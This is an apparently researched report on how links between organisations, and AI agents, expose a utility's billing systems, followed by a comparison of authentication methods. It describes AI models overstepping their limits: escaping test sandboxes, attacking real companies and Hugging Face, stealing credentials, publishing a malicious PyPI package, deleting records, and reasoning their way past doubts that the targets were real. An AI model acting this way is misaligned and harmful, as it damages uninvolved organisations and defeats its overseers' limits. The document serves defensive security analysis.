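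Two cases from November 2026 suggest that the problem has continued. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) concerns the cloud backup services of ConnectWise, which supplies software to firms that run other companies' IT. A tenant is one customer's separate area within Microsoft's service. Least privilege is hard to apply to backup software because it has to read everything it backs up. At the end of the month, Salesforce was keeping apps from Conga, another software vendor, switched off during a security investigation, according to Martech Notes' *Salesforce Keeps Conga Connected Apps Disabled During Security Investigation* (2026). It is too early to treat the Conga case as comparable to the Drift breach.

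In the Drift and Klue cases, a customer could have protected its own passwords perfectly and still lost data, because the vendor held a working token. Utilities run the same risk with their payment and billing vendors.

### Payment outages at utilities

There is less evidence from utilities themselves, and it mostly concerns interrupted service. CUSI, a company in Jonesboro, Arkansas, provides billing software and payment portals to utilities. From 10 October 2026, some of these utilities' customers could not pay online, according to notices in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado cited in *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments* (Topping, 2026).

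The outage is well documented, but an attack on CUSI isn't. Kempner Water Supply Corporation in Texas told customers that its payment processor, which it didn't name, had suffered a security incident over the weekend. Kempner's payment portal identifies CUSI as the platform provider. CUSI hasn't explained the cause or full scope of the outage, and didn't answer Topping's request for comment. None of the notices Topping quotes mentions stolen customer data, and nobody has established that ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) was involved.

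Penrose Water District in Colorado published the most informative notice. The district said that CUSI had taken the customer portals offline, that payments already submitted were processing as expected, and that the problem was in how payment information moved between CUSI's systems. This suggests a fault in some connection, but either an attack on that connection or a precaution by CUSI's staff could explain it.

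Most utilities with a known recovery date were back to normal within three to five days. The village of Hopedale, Illinois, had its portal working on 13 October, Culleoka in Texas reported everything resolved on the 14th, and Kempner's payments returned on the 15th. At Culleoka, customers with accounts could pay again before guests could. McCoy, another Texas supplier, said its Quick Pay service was unavailable while CUSI's billing team added security protections. CUSI may have been more worried about payments made without logging in, but it has not said so.

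In February 2026, a confirmed ransomware attack on BridgePay, a payment company in Florida, disrupted utility billing in Palm Bay, Florida, and Frisco, Texas. Customers in both cities lost a way to pay, even though the attack was on BridgePay rather than the cities.

Customers can manage with cash, cheques and drop boxes for a few days. But these outages show that disconnecting a link, the step that ended the Drift thefts, disrupts a utility more than a company that can do without its website chatbot for a month. A utility that cuts off its payment vendor stops part of its income and has to explain to customers why they can't pay their bills the usual way, so its managers may hesitate when they need to act quickly.

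### A breach through a customer portal

Large breaches at utilities don't always involve a link. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Georgia Power, Alabama Power Data Breach Hits 400,000 Accounts*, Southern Company began notifying the holders of about 400,000 accounts in early October 2026 that intruders had accessed their account information. The intruders came through the online portal where households see their bills. Swartz (2026), in *Georgia Power data breach hits 300,000 customers*, puts about 300,000 of those affected at Georgia Power, roughly one in nine of its customers, and the rest at its sister utilities in Alabama and Mississippi.

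The data included names, addresses, phone numbers and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, but not bank account or card numbers. For an individual, this is probably worse than anything Huntress lost through Klue. An intruder's route is therefore a poor indicator of how serious the breach is.

A breach of a company's own portal differs from a breach of a link in who can notice it. Georgia Power found the intrusion by monitoring its own system, and had spoken to its regulator by the Friday of the same week. Cloudflare had to wait for two other companies to tell it. The remedies also differ. Better control of partners' tokens would not have protected Georgia Power's customers if the intruder used ordinary customer logins, and the company has not disclosed how the intruder used the portal. Counting the Georgia Power breach as evidence about integrations would overstate how often links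 fail at utilities.

### What the cases can show about agents

The intruders who breached Drift, an AI chatbot, stole the tokens that connected it to its customers' systems. They could have done the same to a connected program that didn't use AI. CyberScoop's headline called Drift an AI agent, but nothing in the investigators' accounts suggests that the chatbot did anything unusual, so the breach does not count as an agent incident.

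The cases do measure how much a breached link exposes. An AI agent that obtained Drift's tokens in August 2025 could have read the same records at the same organisations as the script did, though probably not many more.

An agent might find more secrets in the stolen data. After attackers stole its support cases, Cloudflare searched them for text that looked like a key or token. A language model can also recognise a password described in ordinary words and work out which system it opens. It could do this during the export, before the victim learns of the theft. Nobody knows how many more secrets it would find.

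The cases can't show whether an agent would have obtained the tokens. At Salesloft, the intruders got into the company's GitHub account and then into Drift's cloud environment, but the company didn't explain how they did either. At Klue, CrowdStrike could not find out how the intruder got the first credential. Getting it might have taken months of skilled work, or the intruder might have found a key in a file, and an agent's chances would be very different in those two situations.

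Failed attacks also rarely become public, so nobody knows how many other vendors the same groups tried without getting in. Even the success rate of human attackers is therefore unknown, and multiplying 700 organisations by a guess about how capable AI agents are would not produce a meaningful forecast.

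## What have AI agents done inside other organisations' systems?

AI agents have broken into other organisations' live systems several times since September 2025. In some cases, people directed them to. In others, the agents attacked real targets during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Most of the known entry routes were weak passwords, exposed credentials and software flaws. In two of the incidents, the agents may have got in partly through a standing link between organisations, and neither incident was at a utility.

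The published accounts come mostly from AI companies writing about their own models or networks. These companies explain more than Salesloft did about the Drift breach, partly because they kept transcripts of what their models did. But each company chose what to publish, and most of the organisations the agents entered are unnamed, so outsiders can't compare the companies' accounts with the victims'.

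### Agents that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected that September. It believed that the Chinese government backed the group behind the campaign. The Information reported that the group manipulated Claude's coding tool into trying to infiltrate 30 targets, including big technology firms, financial institutions, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. The group succeeded "in a small number of cases". Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the targets.

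Most of the 30 attempts therefore seem to have failed. Anthropic could count the failures because the attackers were using its product. It also said the agents worked faster than any human hacker could, though ordinary scripts are fast too.

Hackers also had help from the Claude chatbot when they broke into OpenAI in September 2026, according to one line in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Washington Post's reporting. Help from a chatbot can mean anything from explaining an error message to running the whole attack, so we can learn little about autonomous agents from this case.

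### Cathedral's agents at Anthropic

In an authorised test, AI agents found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The security company Cathedral ran the agents under a programme in which Anthropic lets outside researchers look for flaws in its systems. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months earlier. The agents used flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration and sales. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and messages about advanced models on Slack, the workplace chat service.

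Anthropic confirms that Cathedral's researchers got into its sales, human resources and IT systems, but says they reached only limited information. It says they saw business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts, but did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's AI code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy).

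The "under 12 hours" may cover only the successful attempt. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software, and turned to the third-party tools only after that failed. Neither Chowdhary nor 凤凰网 describes how much Cathedral's staff steered the agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the agents themselves.

The companies also disagree about who behaved properly. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated what the findings mean for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has raised $160 million and recently won contracts with three federal agencies, so alarm is good for its business, while Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Both companies agree that the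 agents got in and roughly where they did so.

An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off the access the same day. The statement is unclear about how much the monitoring missed and whether "the same day" means the day of the alert or the day of Cathedral's report. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

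An unnamed Trump administration official worried that if a new company could do this, Chinese attackers might soon be able to as well. The worry is reasonable because, although Cathedral's permission removed the legal risk, there is no sign in either company's account that it came with a login or any other help getting in.

### Did Cathedral's agents cross a link?

In Cathedral's incident, the agents reached one company's data through software from other companies. Of all the incidents, this looks most like the misuse of a link between organisations, but an agent can exploit a flaw in a supplier's software without using a link. If Anthropic kept its salary records in a vendor's HR program, for example, an agent that broke into the program could read them there without crossing any connection between the two companies. The agent would be misusing a link only if it used the vendor's standing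 access to fetch data that Anthropic keeps somewhere else.

The Slack messages are the best evidence for a link. Slack is neither a sales tool nor an HR tool, so the agents probably moved from one system to another. They could have used a tool with permission to read Slack, a password they found along the way, or a flaw in how Anthropic had set up Slack.

Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Washington Post's invitation. He treats the break-in as an example of a wider problem, and Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes him as calling the linking of third-party applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone. According to 凤凰网, he also thinks Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His description carries some weight because he had read the report, which most commentators hadn't.

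Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it, then turned it back on. This would suit a flaw inside the software, but disabling a program also cuts its links, so the response doesn't show whether a link was involved. Cathedral told the vendors about the flaws and has withheld their names for security reasons. The route hasn't been published, so a link is a likely but unconfirmed part of it.

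### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and switched off the filters that block it in its products. The models were not supposed to have access to the open internet, but they obtained it.

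The agents then worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and took test solutions from the live database that its service depends on. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

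Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). The agents reached five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark, one database, internal credentials, groups of servers and some of Hugging Face's code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, though Dubach cautions that this doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made one. The company also found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, according to The Record.

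The agents' narrow goal limited what they took. The attackers who used Klue's tokens seem to have exported everything they could reach, whereas these agents apparently sought only the datasets that might contain answers. To find those datasets, the agents still collected credentials and moved through parts of the network that had nothing to do with the test. If a partner's agent went looking for one missing payment, it might likewise take little of a utility's data but get into many of its systems.

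Hugging Face was the first to announce the intrusion, and may also have been the first to notice it. It said it had detected and stopped the intrusion and suspected an AI agent, but didn't yet know whose. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's part only the following week. OpenAI says its security team had also spotted unusual activity internally. When the two companies made contact, Hugging Face was already containing the damage.

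OpenAI's later review found that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services during the incident. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. They only read the contents of the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Models had entered a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI has seen no sign of wider harm to those services.

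These smaller entries may be more relevant to utilities than the main attack. Few intruders can find unknown flaws in a technology company's servers, but using a key that someone has left in public takes little skill. The models used working keys they came across, rather than targeting those four services in particular. If one of those keys had been the payment company's token for the hypothetical utility, an agent could have ended up in the billing system.

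### Claude's break-ins during security tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations. A second search, in August, found a fourth.

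All four began with the same kind of exercise, known as capture the flag, in which Claude had to break into another machine on a made-up network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

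In the most damaging incident, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company and attacked it instead. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model recognised at some point that the company was real, but this never made it stop. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the network allowed access.

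An agent could easily make the same mistake on a business link. If the payment company's agent can open every account in the billing system, it may conclude that every account is part of its job.

Claude Mythos 5 reached its victim indirectly, by uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It expected the made-up company's computers to install the package. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed, and eventually found an email service that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it, including a scanner at a security company that checks new packages for malicious code. The package sent the scanner's credentials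 to Claude, which had not known that the security company existed, and Claude used them to enter the company's database.

The third model was an internal research prototype. When it couldn't reach its assigned target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It used well-known methods, including reading credentials from a page the company had left exposed. It then found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

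In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, but its first impression is that it was no worse. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

None of the victims raised the alarm. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package, but only after the fifteen systems had run it.

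The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the report, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a network left open by mistake can't explain this case.

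### Did the models think the targets were real?

If Claude attacked real companies only because someone had told it they were simulated, the remedy is to set up tests properly, and the incidents have little bearing on agents that do ordinary business. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values and pointing out that the models had kept to their assigned task.

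Anthropic revised its view in the later assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models showed both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking at about the same rate. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the surrounding story. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model in the incident, which had the same information.

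Early in the original run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the machines' calendars showed the year 2026.

The prototype may have stopped only by luck, because it carried on with the attack most of the time when Anthropic re-ran it from similar points. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear statements of what an agent may touch therefore seem to influence some models, but a utility would be unwise to rely on them, given how Mythos 5 behaved.

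Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to attack anything, and it is probably right about break-ins this severe. But Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults, both in hacking exercises and elsewhere. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices, a practice it had earlier called unethical. An agent that can do that could presumably also persuade itself that editing customers' account details is an acceptable way to clear a backlog of payments.

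METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, is investigating the Claude incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR and Redwood Research are also assessing how the OpenAI models behaved at Hugging Face. Until they report, the explanations of why the models acted as they did come from the companies that trained them.

### How many of the routes were links?

Few of the agents came in through a standing link between organisations.

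| Incident | How the agents got in | Who noticed | Was a standing link the way in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Unclear | Anthropic, whose product the attackers used | Unclear |
| Early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic, in August | Unclear |
| Opus 4.7, found July 2026 | Basic weaknesses in the company's own systems | Anthropic | No |
| Mythos 5, found July 2026 | A malicious package that a scanner installed automatically | Anthropic; PyPI removed the package | Yes, loosely |
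| Research prototype, found July 2026 | Exposed credentials and a flawed web application | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen credentials and unknown flaws | Hugging Face and, separately, OpenAI | No sign of one |
| OpenAI's models at four other services, July 2026 | Credentials exposed in public | OpenAI's review | No |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Flaws in other vendors' software | Anthropic, in part, before Cathedral reported it | Probably for part of the route |

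The Mythos 5 incident is the better documented of the two possible cases. The security company's scanner fetched new packages from PyPI and ran them without anyone approving each one, which fits the definition of a link. Unlike the utility, which has an agreement with its payment company, the scanner's owner had no agreement with the people whose code it was running, because anyone can publish on PyPI. Anthropic believes the scanner still treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The utility's nearest equivalent to these packages is the note a customer attaches to a payment.

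The scanner, whose job was to handle suspicious code, also held credentials for the company's database. The link let the agent's code into the scanner, and the agent used the credentials to reach the company's records. The damage would have been smaller if only one of these problems had existed.

None of these accounts describes an agent in a utility's billing link. The concern about such links is based on their having weaknesses similar to those in the accounts. The similarity is fairly strong for exposed credentials but weak for unknown flaws in a technology company's servers. None of the accounts describes an agent following an instruction hidden in a business document, either. The espionage group did manipulate Claude, but it was operating Claude directly, so it didn't need to plant text in someone else's data.

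The lack of cases in which agents exploited links between organisations is weak evidence that they can't. The agents in the tests started without a partner's credentials, so they looked for whatever was open to everyone. An agent at a payment company would already have a valid token, so it wouldn't need to break in.

### Controlled tests

Incidents show what agents have done, but not how often they would do it. To measure that, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, with a task that could only be solved by going outside the limits in the instructions. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to about 30% of the time.

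These figures measure willingness, because a model counted as harmful if it took the action, whether or not the action would have worked against a defended system. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate what they would do to a real company. But Mythos 5 wrongly said the same thing during the real incident, so a model's statement that its environment is simulated isn't much reassurance.

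As evidence of the models' skill, OpenAI cites the AI Security Institute's tests on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model has to carry out a long series of steps to complete an attack. OpenAI reads the results as showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain such operations, and sees the Hugging Face incident as a sign that this ability carries over to real systems. The incident shows that the skill isn't limited to practice networks, but one incident can't establish a success rate.

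A cyber range is a harder test than many real links would be. Claude needed only basic weaknesses to enter the organisations' systems in Anthropic's first three incidents. An API that returns any customer's record to any caller with a valid token is even easier to exploit, so a model that fails at the last stage of a long simulated attack might still copy every customer's balance at the utility.

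The first three incidents found in Anthropic's own search involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how often an agent would succeed if it tried, because in most runs the model probably had no reason to look beyond the exercise, and at least two of the three incidents began when the model couldn't reach its intended target. The prototype's scan is more informative, since it covered about 9,000 systems and led to a break-in at one company's application. The chance of breaking into any particular organisation was low, but scanning takes an agent almost no effort, so it could try enough systems to succeed anyway.

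The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests also ran without the safeguards that the companies put on their released products. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, so a payment company that uses a commercial agent would have some protection that these tests lacked. However, the espionage group in 2025 used Anthropic's ordinary coding tool through ordinary accounts, and still got into a few of its targets before Anthropic banned it.

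## How should each side prove who is calling?

A caller can prove its identity by sending a secret that the other side recognises, or by signing something with a key that it never sends. Anyone who copies the secret can use it to impersonate the caller, but a copied signature is much less useful because the caller makes a new one each time.

An intruder might copy the token or key that the payment company's software sends to the hypothetical water utility, perhaps from a log file or backup, and try it from another computer. What the intruder can then do depends on the authentication method the two organisations chose.

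The utility has to prove its identity too, or the payment company might send its token to an impostor. The utility does this with a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for a server's name and public key. Browsers check the same kind of certificate when people visit their bank's website. The check is part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, which every method below should use. When the utility's software calls the payment company, for instance to fetch a file, the utility needs a credential from the payment company.

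### Passwords and static keys

With a shared password, the payment company's software logs in to the utility's system much as an employee would. The utility compares the name and password with its records and opens a session. Other programs and people may use the same password, so the utility must find them all before changing it.

A static API key is a long string that the software attaches to every request. The utility can give each partner a different key and cancel one without disturbing the others. But passwords and static keys don't normally expire, so the intruder's copy works from anywhere until someone changes or cancels the original, which could take years.

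Static keys are still common in software for AI agents. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or similar long-lived tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The paper also cites a count of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked. These are public projects, so payment companies may do better.

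### Bearer tokens and the refresh problem

With an ordinary bearer token, the payment company's software presents its own credential to the utility's authorisation server, receives an access token that lasts perhaps an hour, and attaches it to each request. An intruder who copies the token can use it until it expires.

In an hour, the intruder could read 3,600 of the utility's 200,000 balances at one request a second, or all of them at 56 requests a second. A short credential lifetime therefore helps much more if the utility also limits how fast a partner can read balances.

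A one-hour limit on access tokens helps very little if the intruder also has the refresh token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains that refresh tokens attract attackers because they represent all the access that a client has received. An intruder who can use one gets a new access token whenever the old one expires, so the limit only forces them to renew 24 times a day. This is why Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens.

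If a company has its own credential with the authorisation server, OAuth requires it to present that credential along with the refresh token, so a stolen refresh token is not enough on its own. This credential is often a client secret, essentially a password for software. If the payment company keeps both on one server, an intruder who finds the refresh token will probably find the secret too. The nightly posting job normally has no refresh token and gets each access token with the client secret alone, so an intruder needs only the secret to do the same.

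The authorisation server can catch some thefts through rotation, which means issuing a new refresh token at every renewal and cancelling the old one. If an intruder and the payment company both hold the same token, whichever uses it second will present a cancelled one. The server can't distinguish the intruder from the company, so it cancels the current token too, and the company has to obtain permission again. Rotation detects the theft only after both have tried to renew. If the company renews once a day, the intruder could have most of a day before anyone finds out.

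Agents may make refresh tokens harder to avoid. South points out that an agent's task can outlast its first access token, so the agent needs some way to renew the token without gaining more access than the task requires.

### Certificates on both sides

In mutual TLS, the client has a certificate as well as the server. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, combine it with OAuth. In the invented example, it would work like this:

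1. The payment company's software connects to the utility's authorisation server. The server sends its certificate and asks for one in return.
2. The software sends its own certificate and signs part of the exchange with its private key. The server checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. This shows that the software holds the private key, which never leaves the payment company.
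3. The server confirms that the certificate is the one it expects from the payment company. It issues an access token tied to the certificate's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the certificate.
4. The software connects to the utility's API with the same certificate and attaches the token. The API server compares the fingerprints and refuses the request if they differ.

The intruder's copy of the token is useless because the intruder can't complete the connection as the payment company. A copied refresh token doesn't help either, since using it requires the same private key. But Campbell and colleagues stress that logging in with a certificate and tying tokens to it are separate features. A utility that adopts only the certificate login still issues bearer tokens.

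Mutual TLS can be awkward to run. Many organisations end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that shares incoming traffic among several servers. The API server behind it never receives the caller's certificate, and the standard doesn't specify how the load balancer should pass on the certificate's details. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that if the load balancer forwards everything it receives from outside, an attacker may be able to add forged certificate details. Certificates also expire, so a payment link may stop working if someone forgets to renew one.

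### Signed client assertions

A signed client assertion replaces the client secret with a signature, without changing how the two computers connect.

1. The payment company creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the utility.
2. When its software needs a token, it writes a short statement that identifies the payment company, names the utility's authorisation server and expires soon. It signs the statement with the private key.
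3. The server checks the signature, the time and its own name, and issues an access token.

The utility stores only the public key, so a break-in there would not reveal the payment company's private key. But the signature protects only the request for a token. If the server issues a bearer token, an intruder who copies it can use it until it expires. The intruder can't renew it without the private key, even with the refresh token.

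These standards still need occasional repairs. In June 2025, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) proposed changes to the rules for signed assertions and to RFC 9700, then five months old, because researchers had found new threats.

### Tokens bound to a key

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties the token to a key without needing certificates. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe the exchange:

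1. The client asks for a token and attaches a proof, which is a small signed note. It contains the client's public key, the type and address of the request, the time and a unique identifier.
2. The authorisation server ties the access token to that public key.
3. For every API request, the client signs a new proof, which now also contains a fingerprint of the token.
4. The API server checks that the proof is recent, that it matches the request and the token, and that its key is the one to which the token is tied. Otherwise it refuses.

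An intruder who copies only the token can't use it. If they also copy a proof, they may be able to repeat that type of request at the same address for a few seconds or minutes. The proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, so someone who captured the posting of a $40 payment could perhaps change it to $4,000. The utility can prevent this by accepting each proof only once, by requiring a signature over the whole request, or by using mutual TLS.

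DPoP also doesn't authenticate the client. For a company with its own credential, the standard relies on that credential to protect the refresh token and doesn't tie the refresh token to the DPoP key. If the credential is a client secret, an intruder who copies both the secret and the refresh token can request new access tokens tied to their own key. DPoP therefore works best together with signed assertions or mutual TLS.

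The API server also has to support DPoP. An older server that doesn't will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. This makes it easier to introduce DPoP in stages, but DPoP won't protect the utility's data until the utility updates that server.

### Short-lived workload identities

A workload is a running program, and a workload identity comes from the platform that runs it, usually a cloud provider.

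1. The platform knows which program it started, and gives the program a signed statement of identity that soon expires.
2. The program presents the statement to the utility's authorisation server. The utility has already configured the server to trust that platform's statements about this particular program.
3. The server returns a short-lived access token.

With cloud workload identity, nobody has to store a long-lived secret, so an intruder won't find one in an old backup. But if the access token is a bearer token, an intruder who copies it can use it until it expires. Ganesan ranks ways of protecting an agent's keys on four levels and puts cloud workload identity by itself on the second lowest. Ganesan also notes that it is poorly suited to developers' laptops.

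The table compares what the intruder gains in each case, assuming that any private key stays safe at the payment company.

| Method | Value of a copied token, key or password | If the intruder also copies the refresh token and any client secret |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password or static API key | Works until someone changes it | Nothing more to copy |
| Bearer token with a client secret | Works until it expires | The intruder can keep renewing it |
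| Bearer token with signed assertions | Works until it expires | The intruder can't renew it |
| Bearer token from a workload identity | Works until it expires | Usually nothing more to copy |
| DPoP with a client secret | Useless without a fresh proof | The intruder can get new tokens |
| DPoP with signed assertions | Useless without a fresh proof | The intruder can't renew it |
| Mutual TLS with tokens tied to the certificate | Useless | The intruder can't renew it |

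### The FAPI 2.0 profile

Like the OAuth 2.1 draft, RFC 9700 recommends but does not require tokens tied to a key, since a system's design or performance may rule them out. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) is stricter. A profile is a set of choices within a broader standard, and the OpenID Foundation first developed this one for finance. It allows only tokens that work only for the sender they are tied to, through mutual TLS or DPoP. The client must also authenticate by mutual TLS or a signed assertion rather than a client secret, which closes the gap in DPoP.

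The profile also forbids routine rotation of refresh tokens. With these protections in place, rotation adds no security, and a client that fails to receive or save the new token is locked out. For permissions that last days or weeks, the profile suggests access tokens that last minutes or hours. The drawback of very short lifetimes is that every renewal depends on the authorisation server being available.

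Researchers have checked the design mathematically, but at publication the detailed analysis covered only exchanges in which a customer gives consent. It did not cover the client credentials grant, which the profile permits and the utility's nightly job uses. The grant is still reasonable to use because the same signatures protect the token, but the assurance is weaker for the link that reaches all 200,000 accounts.

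### Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach

An agent that can read a key can also leak it. A vault avoids this by making the call on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees the key. The agent names a connection and writes the request. A separate trusted component adds the key and sends the request, but only if it is going to the address registered for that connection. The agent then gets the reply.

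Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault in two experiments on 27 September 2026. One gave test code access to a GitHub connection, and the other gave it access to a connection to FRED, an economic data service. The code ran a fixed list of checks. It looked for keys in its own settings, in the requests it had prepared and in a dozen places where programs often store credentials. It called three websites that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached the key to a request for the wrong address. It also called an unrelated API, which should refuse a call without a credential. The GitHub call had to succeed, because a program with no network access would pass all the other checks.

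All 16 scored security checks gave the expected result. The FRED connection failed, though, because the vault put the key in the request's header and FRED requires it in the web address. No key leaked, but the failure shows that storing a key safely doesn't ensure the connection is set up correctly.

This is reasonable evidence that the vault does its basic job. But the checks followed a script, so they don't show how well the vault would resist an agent that kept looking for a way round it. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens if an approved address redirects the request elsewhere or if an attacker controls the approved service. They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts the keys it stores.

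A vault at the payment company lowers the utility's risk of a leak, but anyone who copies a static key from the vault still gets all the access it grants. A vault also stores many keys in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with its Spaces service, and advised them to replace their keys.

### Hardware-bound authentication for agents

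Ganesan would give the agent no reusable secret at all. The design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key that stays on their phone or computer. Passkeys need a human gesture each time, so an agent can't use them unattended. Ganesan's alternative has four steps:

1. A separate program called the authenticator creates a key pair for one service, and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip. A person approves the new credential, and limits on its use, with an ordinary passkey.
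2. When the agent wants to call the service, it asks the authenticator to sign. The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address, which it takes from the live connection, so the model can't choose it.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the approved limits and signs it, along with a counter that rises each time. For risky actions, it first asks the person to approve.
4. The service checks the signature and the counter, and returns a short-lived token tied to the agent's key through DPoP. A counter that fails to rise suggests that someone has cloned the key, so the service revokes the credential.

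If planted text sends the agent to an attacker's website, the agent has no key for that site and can't log in. Malicious software on the same computer finds no credentials to copy. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting the AI tools installed there to search for secrets.

A utility could base its rules on how well the key is protected. Ganesan's lowest level is for keys held in ordinary software, the second-highest is for keys in a security chip on an ordinary computer, and the highest is for keys inside hardware that also isolates the agent's code. The utility might accept any level for reading one balance but require a security chip for posting payments.

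Nobody has built the full system yet. Ganesan judges from accounts of five recent incidents, not from a test, that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. The weakest point is probably on the agent's computer. The chip stops anyone copying the key, but most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and an intruder with administrator rights could defeat the authenticator's check. People may also start approving requests without reading them.

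Two companies linking their servers can already get much of the benefit of Ganesan's design, because the payment company can keep the private key for mutual TLS or DPoP in a hardware module. The design would add more where an agent runs on an employee's laptop and picks up whatever credentials are there.

### When the caller's own machine or agent is the problem

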